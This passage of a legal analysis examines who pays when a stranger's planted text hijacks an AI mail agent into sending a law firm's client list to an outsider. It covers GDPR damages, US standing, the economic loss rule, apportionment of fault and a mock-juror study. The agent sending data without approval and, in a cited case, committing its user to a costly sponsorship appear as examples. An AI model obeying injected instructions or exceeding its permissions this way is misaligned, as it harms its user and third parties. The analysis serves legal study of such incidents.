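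### Loss of control in Germany and the UK

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, made these claims easier on 18 November 2024 (VI ZR 10/24) by holding that losing control of personal data is itself damage, even if the claimant proves neither misuse nor fear. In that case, outsiders had used Facebook's contact-import function to match phone numbers to people's profiles. The default setting had let everyone search for a user by number.

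The court sent the case back to the appeal court in Cologne with guidance on how much to award. It said judges should consider how sensitive the data is, how many people received it, for how long, and whether the claimant can regain control, for example by changing a phone number. The cost of regaining control can serve as a guide. The court had no legal objection to around €100 in such a case and strongly doubted that less than €10 would be effective compensation. A claimant who proves psychological effects beyond the usual nuisance should get more.

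A company can still defend itself by showing that nobody lost control of any data. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) gives the example of data that was on an unsecured server but that no one downloaded. The German court confirmed in *VI ZR 186/22* (2025) that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough for compensation.

In November 2025 the court ruled in a case against a music streaming service whose users' names and email addresses hackers had offered for sale on the darknet. The service argued that the claimant's email address had already leaked elsewhere. The court held that an earlier leak could reduce the compensation but did not rule out damage. It also allowed the claimant to seek a declaration that the service must pay for future financial losses, although three years had passed without any. Ana's clients could ask for the same kind of declaration to cover fraud that hasn't happened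 yet.

Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) criticizes this line of cases. It argues that the Court of Justice treats loss of control as a possible cause of damage, so the claimant must still prove the damage, and that nobody can lose control of the same data twice. It also reports that a district court in Bremen has refused to follow the Federal Court. Allnutt and Becker, by contrast, think that *Brillen Rottler* supports the Federal Court, because the Court of Justice held there that non-material damage includes loss of control if the claimant "actually suffered such damage". Their reading is more natural, but defendants can still rely on the condition. A court in Erfurt had referred the question to the Court of Justice, but the referral was withdrawn in February 2026 before the Court answered it.

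If Ana's list has 300 people on it and a German court awards each of them €100, the total is €30,000. If the same comment made the app leak similar lists from 500 firms, the total would be €15 million. Few people would hire a lawyer over €100, so a group claim is a bigger risk to the app maker than a claim from any one client.

Awards can be much higher when the consequences are serious. In October 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay €50,000 to a researcher after the EU's anti-fraud office disclosed information about her. She had lost the offer of a professorship and had medical evidence of harm to her health, according to JD Supra's *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*. That case fell under separate rules for EU institutions, so it is only a rough guide to claims against companies.

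Compensation for loss of control alone is harder to get in Britain. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users, holding that loss of control alone did not count as damage under pre-GDPR data protection law. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that claims under the current law have no threshold of seriousness and that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. The claimants were police officers whose pension statements had been sent to old addresses, and most could not show that anyone had opened the letters. Ana's British clients would do better to rely on a well-founded fear of misuse than on loss of control alone.

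### Standing after *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

A claimant in a US federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury of her own. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021, text on Leagle), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete injury and could claim damages.

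A risk of future harm may let someone ask for a court order but is not enough for damages, according to *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Within days of the TransUnion ruling, lawyers told Bloomberg Law that it would probably reduce privacy class actions. *Supreme Court's TransUnion Ruling Curbs Consumer Privacy Claims* (2021) gave data breaches without later fraud as an example of where the issue arises.

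Ana's clients resemble the 1,853 more than the others, because their details reached an outsider. But federal appeals courts disagree about which disclosures count. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan* (2023), the Second Circuit held that a former employee had standing after hackers obtained her name and social security number. In *Baysal v. Midvale* (2023), the Seventh Circuit rejected a claim over exposed driving licence numbers, partly because such numbers are not embarrassing or especially private. Names and business email addresses are even less private, so clients with no sign of fraud could easily lose on this point.

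Plaintiffs may fare better in state court, since states set their own rules on who can sue. For this reason, Justice Clarence Thomas warned in his *TransUnion* dissent that the company's win might prove a "pyrrhic victory", as JD Supra notes.

### The economic loss rule

Ana's firm has standing, because lost business is a concrete injury. Its obstacle is the economic loss rule, which generally bars recovery in negligence or product liability for purely financial loss without personal injury or property damage. English negligence law has a similar rule. The client list is still in Ana's mailbox, undamaged, so the 100,000 loss is purely financial.

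Courts have two main reasons for the rule. One is that financial losses can spread without an obvious limit. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and nearby businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court refused to make the gas company compensate businesses that had suffered no physical damage, because it saw no workable way to decide which of them should recover.

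The other is that businesses can allocate financial risks by contract. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), hackers had stolen card details from a supermarket chain, and banks wanted the chain to pay for replacing the cards. The banks had no direct contract with the chain, but a series of contracts within the card networks connected them. The Seventh Circuit rejected the negligence claims because the banks had accepted the networks' rules on who pays. A similar series of contracts connects Ana's firm, the app maker and the AI vendor, so the vendor would rely heavily on this case.

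The rule has exceptions. In *Dittman v. UPMC*, the case about an employer's stolen staff data, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court also held that the rule doesn't apply when the defendant's duty exists independently of any contract. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court let a restaurant claim lost profits from a builder whose delays kept it closed. The restaurant's landlord had hired the builder, but the work was meant to benefit that particular restaurant. Ana could argue the same about an app maker that built a mail assistant for small firms, but she could hardly argue it about a vendor that sells one model for every purpose.

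Because of this rule, Ana has to rely on her contract with the app maker. Contract law does compensate lost profit, but her contract may exclude it or cap her claim at 240. Her firm's best chance of recovering more is to defeat those terms, so suing the app maker is usually better than suing the vendor. A trade secret claim against the stranger could also cover lost business, if she can find him.

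Her clients face the same rule when they sue in negligence for money lost to fraud or time spent changing their details. Some states let such claims proceed after a data breach, while others leave victims to rely on contracts or statutes.

### California's statutory damages

California avoids part of this problem by setting an amount per person. Under section 1798.150 of its Civil Code, a consumer can recover her actual loss or a sum within a fixed range, whichever is greater. The range has been $107 to $799 per consumer per incident since 1 January 2025 (Cole and Ocampo, 2025, *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025*). The state adjusts it for inflation in January of every odd-numbered year, so the next change is due on 1 January 2027.

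For 300 people, the range is $32,100 to $239,700. Unlike a court applying the GDPR, the court sets the figure by considering factors such as how serious and deliberate the misconduct was and how much the defendant can afford. The consumer must first give the business 30 days to cure the violation, but improving security after the leak does not count as a cure.

Ana's clients would probably get no statutory damages, because the statute doesn't cover ordinary contact details. The patients of a large clinic whose agent leaked medical records could claim them if the clinic's security was unreasonable. In federal court the patients would still need standing. Most of the claimants in *TransUnion*, who also sought damages set by statute, got nothing because they lacked standing.

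### What Ana's firm and her clients could recover

| Claimant | Regime | Likely recoverable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's firm, for lost business | EU product liability | Nothing |
| Ana's firm, for lost business | GDPR | Probably nothing |
| Ana's firm, for lost business | US negligence and product liability | Usually nothing, unless an exception to the economic loss rule applies |
| Clients, for exposed data | EU product liability | Nothing for the exposure, but possibly the cost of a resulting medical condition |
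| Clients, for exposed data | GDPR | Perhaps €100 each in Germany, more for proven distress, plus financial losses |
| Clients, for exposed data | US negligence and product liability | Proven financial losses in some states |
| Clients, for exposed data | California's statute | Nothing for contact details, or $107 to $799 each for sensitive data held by a covered business |

The clients' best claim is under the GDPR, against Ana's firm and the app maker. The vendor is worth suing under product liability law only if someone is hurt or falls ill.

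### Whether strict liability should cover leaks

The EU's directive is hard to defend by its own reasoning. Recital 2 describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The directive also treats security weaknesses as possible defects, yet it leaves out leaks, one of their most common results. It covers deletion, even though people can often restore deleted files but can't undo a leak once a stranger has read the data.

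The GDPR does not fully close this gap, since it may not apply to a vendor whose model runs on someone else's servers. A person whose medical history leaks because of such a model might then have to prove that the vendor was negligent.

Lawmakers had a practical reason to keep the list short, because leaks could produce far more claims than deletions. In the example of the 500 firms, a single comment could expose 150,000 people. Recital 22 refers to the risk of "litigation in an excessive number of cases" when it excludes data used for work. Strict liability might also upset the balance in the GDPR, which does not demand perfect security. But claimants under the directive would still have to prove a defect, and a leak alone would not prove one, which weakens this second objection.

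The case against covering lost business is stronger, because Ana's firm can value and insure its client list much more easily than the vendor can. Some of her loss is also a competitor's gain, so the economy as a whole loses little when a client moves to a rival that charges the same for equally good work.

A narrower extension would avoid most of these difficulties. It could cover only natural persons and sensitive data, such as medical records and passwords, with a fixed range of compensation like California's. A manufacturer could then estimate its liability and insure against it. At €100 each, 150,000 claims would cost €15 million. A large vendor could afford that, but it could bankrupt a small app maker, which would need insurance or a limit on the total. Adding leaks to the directive's list would probably take a new EU law, because Article 3 bars EU countries from having product liability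 rules stricter than the directive, though they can create separate claims outside it.

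## How a loss is divided when several parties are at fault

If Ana overcomes the obstacles to recovering her firm's lost business, including the economic loss rule and the cap in her contract, the court has to divide the 100,000 loss. Suppose it assigns 50% of the fault to the stranger, 20% to the AI vendor, 20% to the app maker and 10% to Ana. Suppose also that both companies can pay and nobody finds the stranger. Ana could receive 90,000, 80,000, 40,000 or nothing, depending on the rule the court applies.

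### Four ways to divide Ana's 100,000

Under several liability, Ana collects only the companies' shares, 20,000 from each. She bears the other 60,000, which is her own 10,000 plus the 50,000 the stranger should have paid.

Under joint and several liability, the court first deducts 10,000 for her own carelessness. She can then collect the remaining 90,000 from either company. If nobody finds the stranger, the companies bear the stranger's share of the loss.

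Some courts and statutes spread a missing party's share over everyone else at fault, in proportion to their own shares. The vendor, the app maker and Ana together have 50 percent of the fault, so each share doubles. The companies pay 40,000 each, and Ana bears 20,000.

Contributory negligence is an older rule that denies a claimant any compensation if her own carelessness contributed to the loss. Under this rule, Ana would receive nothing because she was 10% at fault.

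| Rule | Most Ana can collect from the vendor alone | Most she can collect in total | What she bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Joint and several liability, less her own share | 90,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Stranger's share spread in proportion | 40,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Contributory negligence | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

English courts generally hold defendants jointly and severally liable when their carelessness caused the same damage, and reduce the award for the claimant's own fault. Ana would therefore probably get 90,000 in an English court.

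Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply contributory negligence to most claims. Most other US states reduce the award instead, though many give nothing to a claimant whose fault reaches 50% or 51%, a cutoff that wouldn't affect Ana.

Many states also limit joint and several liability to defendants whose share of fault reaches a threshold, such as 51%, or 60% in Pennsylvania. The stranger has half the fault in this example, so neither company could reach 51%. A single company that had supplied both the model and the app would have only 40%. Ana would normally get 40,000 in such a state.

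California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses but makes each defendant pay only its own share of non-financial ones, such as distress. Ana's lost business is financial, which suggests she would get 90,000. However, in *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), a California appeals court made a driver who was 20% at fault absorb part of an insolvent defendant's share, twice as much as another defendant who was 10% at fault. If a court treated the missing stranger like an insolvent defendant, Ana would get 80,000. Modern American law spreads an uncollectible share in proportion to fault much more often than equally, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI.

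The vendor objects to joint and several liability because a company with 20% of the fault may pay 90% of the loss. But several liability produces an odder result, because Ana has the least fault and bears three times as much of the loss as either company. Spreading the stranger's share among the others avoids both problems and keeps their burdens in proportion to fault. However, Ana loses more each time another party can't pay. If the app maker went bankrupt, she would bear a third of the loss and the vendor two-thirds. Under joint and several liability, she could still collect 90,000 from the vendor.

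### A client's claim

Suppose the stranger uses the leaked list to cheat one of Ana's clients out of 10,000, and the shares of fault stay the same. The client did nothing wrong, and Ana's firm is now a defendant.

Under several liability, the client collects 2,000 from the vendor, 2,000 from the app maker and 1,000 from Ana's firm, and loses the other 5,000. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the full 10,000 from any of the three. If the court spreads the stranger's share among the three, the client also gets 10,000, with 4,000 from the vendor, 4,000 from the app maker and 2,000 from Ana's firm.

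Contributory negligence has no effect on a client who wasn't careless. The four states that apply it also generally keep joint and several liability, so their rules are harsh on Ana as a claimant, but they are among the best places for her clients to sue. Her firm could have to pay a client's whole loss there even if it was only 10% at fault.

### Contribution between the vendor and the app maker

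Suppose the vendor pays Ana the full 90,000 and seeks contribution from the app maker. If the vendor can recover only the app maker's own 20,000 share, it bears 70,000. If the court also divides the stranger's share between the two companies, each bears 45,000, because they were equally at fault.

California's courts prefer to divide the share of a party that can't pay among those that can. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), the solvent defendants were 10% and 40% at fault, and insolvent ones were responsible for the rest. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the court divided the missing half in proportion to the solvent defendants' fault rather than equally, which raised their shares to 20% and 80%. By the same method, if the app maker had been 30% at fault and the vendor 10%, the vendor could recover 67,500 of its 90,000.

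Contracts can change this division. Under England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a party whose contract with the injured person limits its liability doesn't have to contribute more than that limit. If Ana's contract validly capped the app maker's liability at 240, the vendor could pay her 90,000 and recover only 240 from the app maker. The contract between the companies may also cap or exclude contribution, or replace it with an indemnity.

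Ana's clients could also claim under the EU's product liability directive and the GDPR, if their losses qualified. Liability under both is joint and several, so the clients could recover the full loss from any one of the liable companies. The GDPR lets a company that has paid in full recover the other companies' shares from them, while the directive leaves this to national law.

### Defendants who should have guarded against the wrongdoer

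The American Law Institute, the body of lawyers and judges that writes the Restatements, has proposed a special rule for cases like Ana's. Section 14 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) applies to a defendant who should have protected the victim against "the specific risk of an intentional tort" and didn't. That defendant has joint and several liability for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own.

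In a state that otherwise uses several liability, section 14 would let Ana collect up to 70,000 from one company, made up of that company's own 20,000 share and the stranger's 50,000 share. She could collect another 20,000 from the other company, for a total of 90,000. The rule would also apply to claims against her if a court found that her firm had failed to protect its clients from data thieves. The most the firm could owe the client who lost 10,000 would then rise from 1,000 to 6,000.

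Whether section 14 applies would depend on what the defendant did wrong. Training a model to resist injected instructions mainly defends against people who plant them on purpose, so the rule fits a vendor that neglected this training well. An approval step also prevents innocent mistakes, such as an agent sending a list because it misread a harmless page, so the app maker could argue that its duty to include one wasn't about intentional wrongs. Ana would answer that theft was still one of the specific risks the step should have prevented. The rule wouldn't apply if the author of the text had caused the leak by accident.

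There is no known current count of the states that follow section 14, and courts have disagreed about it even within one state. Indiana's Court of Appeals adopted it in 2012, but in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013, text on FindLaw) the state's Supreme Court set that decision aside and declined to adopt the rule. A motel's former maintenance man had robbed and murdered a guest, James Santelli, in his room. The motel's owner had given the man a master keycard without checking his criminal record, and did not take it back or deactivate it when he walked off the job two days later. A jury put the loss at $2,070,000 and assigned 97% of the fault to the murderer, 2% to the owner and 1% to Santelli. On that division, Santelli's estate would have received $41,400, the owner's 2% share.

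The trial judge ordered a new trial because the evidence didn't support those percentages, and the Supreme Court agreed. But the court held that Indiana's statute required juries to compare the owner's negligence with the murderer's intentional act, and had abolished joint and several liability for such claims. The court also thought that making the owner pay the murderer's share would be inconsistent when the statute gave the owner no right to contribution. If a jury divided Ana's loss as the first Indiana jury did, the vendor and the app maker would pay 2,000 between them. Under several liability, a claimant therefore has to argue about the percentages as well as whether the defendants were careless.

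*The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003), the most detailed survey of how states treat this comparison, found 22 states whose courts had recently considered whether to compare defendants' negligence with other people's intentional wrongs. Fourteen allowed it in at least some cases, and eight refused. Most of the remaining states had kept older rules against the comparison or had never compared the two. These figures don't show how many states had adopted section 14, because a state can compare the two kinds of fault and still impose joint and several liability. Some states have also changed their rules since the survey. Florida was among the eight that refused, but since 2023 its juries have had to consider a criminal's fault in lawsuits against property owners over crimes on their premises.

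Courts that let juries compare carelessness with deliberate harm often say that a negligent defendant should pay only its fair share, and they trust juries to set it. Other courts refuse, stressing the defendant's duty to guard against the wrongdoer or arguing that the two kinds of fault are too different to measure on one scale. Bublick warns that the comparison can cancel that duty in practice. In the Nebraska case over the murder of Brandon Teena, who had told a county sheriff that he had been raped, the trial judge assigned 85% of the $80,000 in non-financial damages to the murderers. That left the county owing about $17,361, including financial damages. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the division because state law didn't allow it.

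Bublick's argument applies well to prompt injection. A court that compares fault will usually assign a thief a large share, so under several liability, the worse the thief behaved, the less the companies that should have stopped him pay. Section 14 corrects this by making those companies liable for his share too. His fault still counts, because a company that pays his share can try to recover it from him.

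The vendor could argue that the court should not divide the loss by percentage at all. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) criticise the Restatement's sections on negligence that enables someone else's wrong, including sections 19 and 34, for treating responsibility partly as a question of how to apportion damages. They argue that case law doesn't support this, because courts treat responsibility as a matter of duty and causation. If a judge agrees, the vendor may owe nothing instead of 20%. The app maker has less to gain from this argument, because it gave the agent access to the mailbox and the power to send messages.

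### When jurors blame the AI

Juries set each party's percentage of fault in many American cases, and some jurors may want to blame the agent. A court can't make the agent pay, so its share has to go to someone else. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on who bears it.

The researchers recruited 199 people in the US through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave each two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, deleted business data and a leaked manuscript. In the manuscript case, an author emailed his unpublished novel to a friend, who uploaded it to a chatbot to get feedback. The company behind the chatbot trained its AI on the upload, and strangers later retrieved long excerpts and posted them online. The author lost a $100,000 book deal.

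Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI couldn't legally be at fault and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money. They could then revise their answers while a calculator showed the effect.

About 36% of the participants blamed the AI in at least one case. They did so more often when the company had helped cause the harm (40% of answers about the manuscript, compared with 10% of answers about the weight-loss plan).

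Three participants started with identical figures in the manuscript case but made different choices once they could no longer blame the AI.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant P167, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant P099, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant P033, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

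Nguyen and colleagues measured the shift in blame in two ways. The first measure assumes that the company should take over all of the AI's share, as P167 decided. By that measure, 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI moved some of the blame to the victim, the user or both. The second assumes that every remaining share should grow in proportion, as in P099's answer. By that measure, only 27% moved extra blame to the victim or the user, as P033's answer did.

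The 73% figure is relevant only if the company should be liable for everything its AI does. The 27% figure doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is better evidence that some jurors become harsher on the people around the AI. Ana could be blamed both as the user and as the victim. If a jury moved ten points of fault from the companies to her, she would get 80,000 under joint and several liability instead of 90,000. Jurors may still think that an AI acted autonomously, even though California's AB 316 bars a defendant from arguing it.

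Learning about the financial consequences had little effect on participants' answers. Some participants learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as contributory negligence, under which a small change in the percentages can decide who pays. Of their 258 answers, 10 then crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had learned rules without one. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for the whole award, and justified the change with a new assumption about what the company had told the user.

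Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could impose joint and several liability on companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, without jurors inventing fault to make a rich defendant pay. Their experiment gives this conclusion only limited support, because participants weren't told how much anyone could pay. A real jury would know that a large AI vendor has more money than Ana. Joint and several liability also wouldn't help victims recover any share of the loss that jurors wrongly blame on them, because courts deduct the victim's share first.

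None of the cases involved hidden text or a hijacked agent. The kidnapping case included a scammer whom the police never found, but participants couldn't assign him any fault, so the study can't show how much fault a jury would assign to Ana's stranger. It also treated the AI's developer and the company deploying it as one party. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and decided online, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with each other.

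### Rules for setting the percentages

The 50-20-20-10 split is only an assumption, and the law has no formula for calculating such a split. Scholars have suggested several ways to decide who should be responsible for an agent.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt would look at each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Evidence could include access to safety tests, power to change the agent's design and financial means. Kolt prefers this to a test based mainly on blame, which would encourage companies to point to their agent's autonomy. Ordinary agency law could strengthen that incentive, because the less a principal controls an agent, the less likely the principal is to be liable for what it does.

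The app maker should bear most of the loss if the test is who could have prevented the leak, since it could have added an approval step, but the vendor has more money to compensate victims. If one comment hit 500 firms like Ana's, their total loss would be more than ten times the annual revenue of an app maker with 20,000 customers who each pay 240 a year. Making the vendor pay because it is rich would compensate more victims but give the app maker less reason to add the approval step.

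Kolt's criteria work better if they are used for separate purposes. The ability to prevent the leak could determine each party's share of the loss, and resources could matter only when a party can't pay. Joint and several liability already has much the same effect, because the claimant can collect the full loss from a liable party with money, and that party can then seek contribution from the others.

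*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes starting with the agent's log and asking four questions about the harmful step. Did the user set a goal? Did a chain of steps connect that goal to the harm? Did the agent stay within its permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or something that affected outsiders?

Ana had given the app permission to send messages, but her log would show the goal of summarizing the page and no reason why that required sending out her client list. The agent also sent the list to an outsider without asking her. Yao would class this as "autonomous drift", compare the agent to an employee who has abandoned his work for his own purposes, and free the user from responsibility. The developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. Ana's 10% share would fall to zero, so she could collect the full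 100,000 under joint and several liability.

This fits her request well but explains the cause badly, because the agent was redirected by a stranger rather than drifting on its own. None of Yao's four cases involves that. In one, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at Davos, and it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao's questions identify when an agent leaves its task, but a court would still have to decide the stranger's share and divide the rest between the vendor and the app maker. Yao also acknowledges that the framework doesn't ensure victims get paid when the liable party has no money.

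The log might still show whether the model issued the command to send the list and whether the app checked that command. Yao suggests that courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logging and kept inadequate records. That would help Ana, who cannot record what happens inside the app.

In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) also compare agents to human staff. A person or business that delegates work may be liable for choosing or supervising the agent carelessly, and sometimes for the agent's wrongs even without carelessness. Applied strictly, this rule could increase the share of the loss that Ana's firm bears when her clients sue, whereas Yao would reduce or remove it.

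The comparison with an employer suits the app maker better than Ana. Employers train their staff and tell them how to work, while Ana chose a finished app whose workings she couldn't see. Gabison and Xian's discussion of costs supports this. They refer to the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, and note that users may be unable to detect an agent's defects or change how it works. In Ana's case, the cheapest precaution was probably the app maker's approval step. Taken literally, the principle would put the whole loss on the app maker even if the vendor had also been careless, so it is more useful as one reason for giving the app maker a larger share.

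Gabison and Xian recommend that providers and users allocate the risk by contract. That could work between the vendor and a large app maker, but not for Ana or her clients. They also write that courts revert to joint and several liability when they can't separate the causes of a harm. That claim is too broad for the US, where states such as Indiana have abolished joint and several liability for most negligence claims.

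Colorado's 2026 statute replacing the state's AI Act divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, Nguyen and colleagues report. But the rule covers only claims under the state's anti-discrimination law over consequential decisions that certain automated systems materially influenced. It might apply if hiring software discriminated against an applicant, but not if the software leaked the applicant's file.

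Colorado's rule covers developers and deployers but not an outsider who hijacks the system, so even as a model for other laws, it would leave the hardest part of Ana's case unresolved. If she sued in Colorado, the state's general rules would apply. These usually make each defendant pay only its own share and allow juries to compare negligence with intentional wrongs. On the assumed percentages, she would probably get 40,000.
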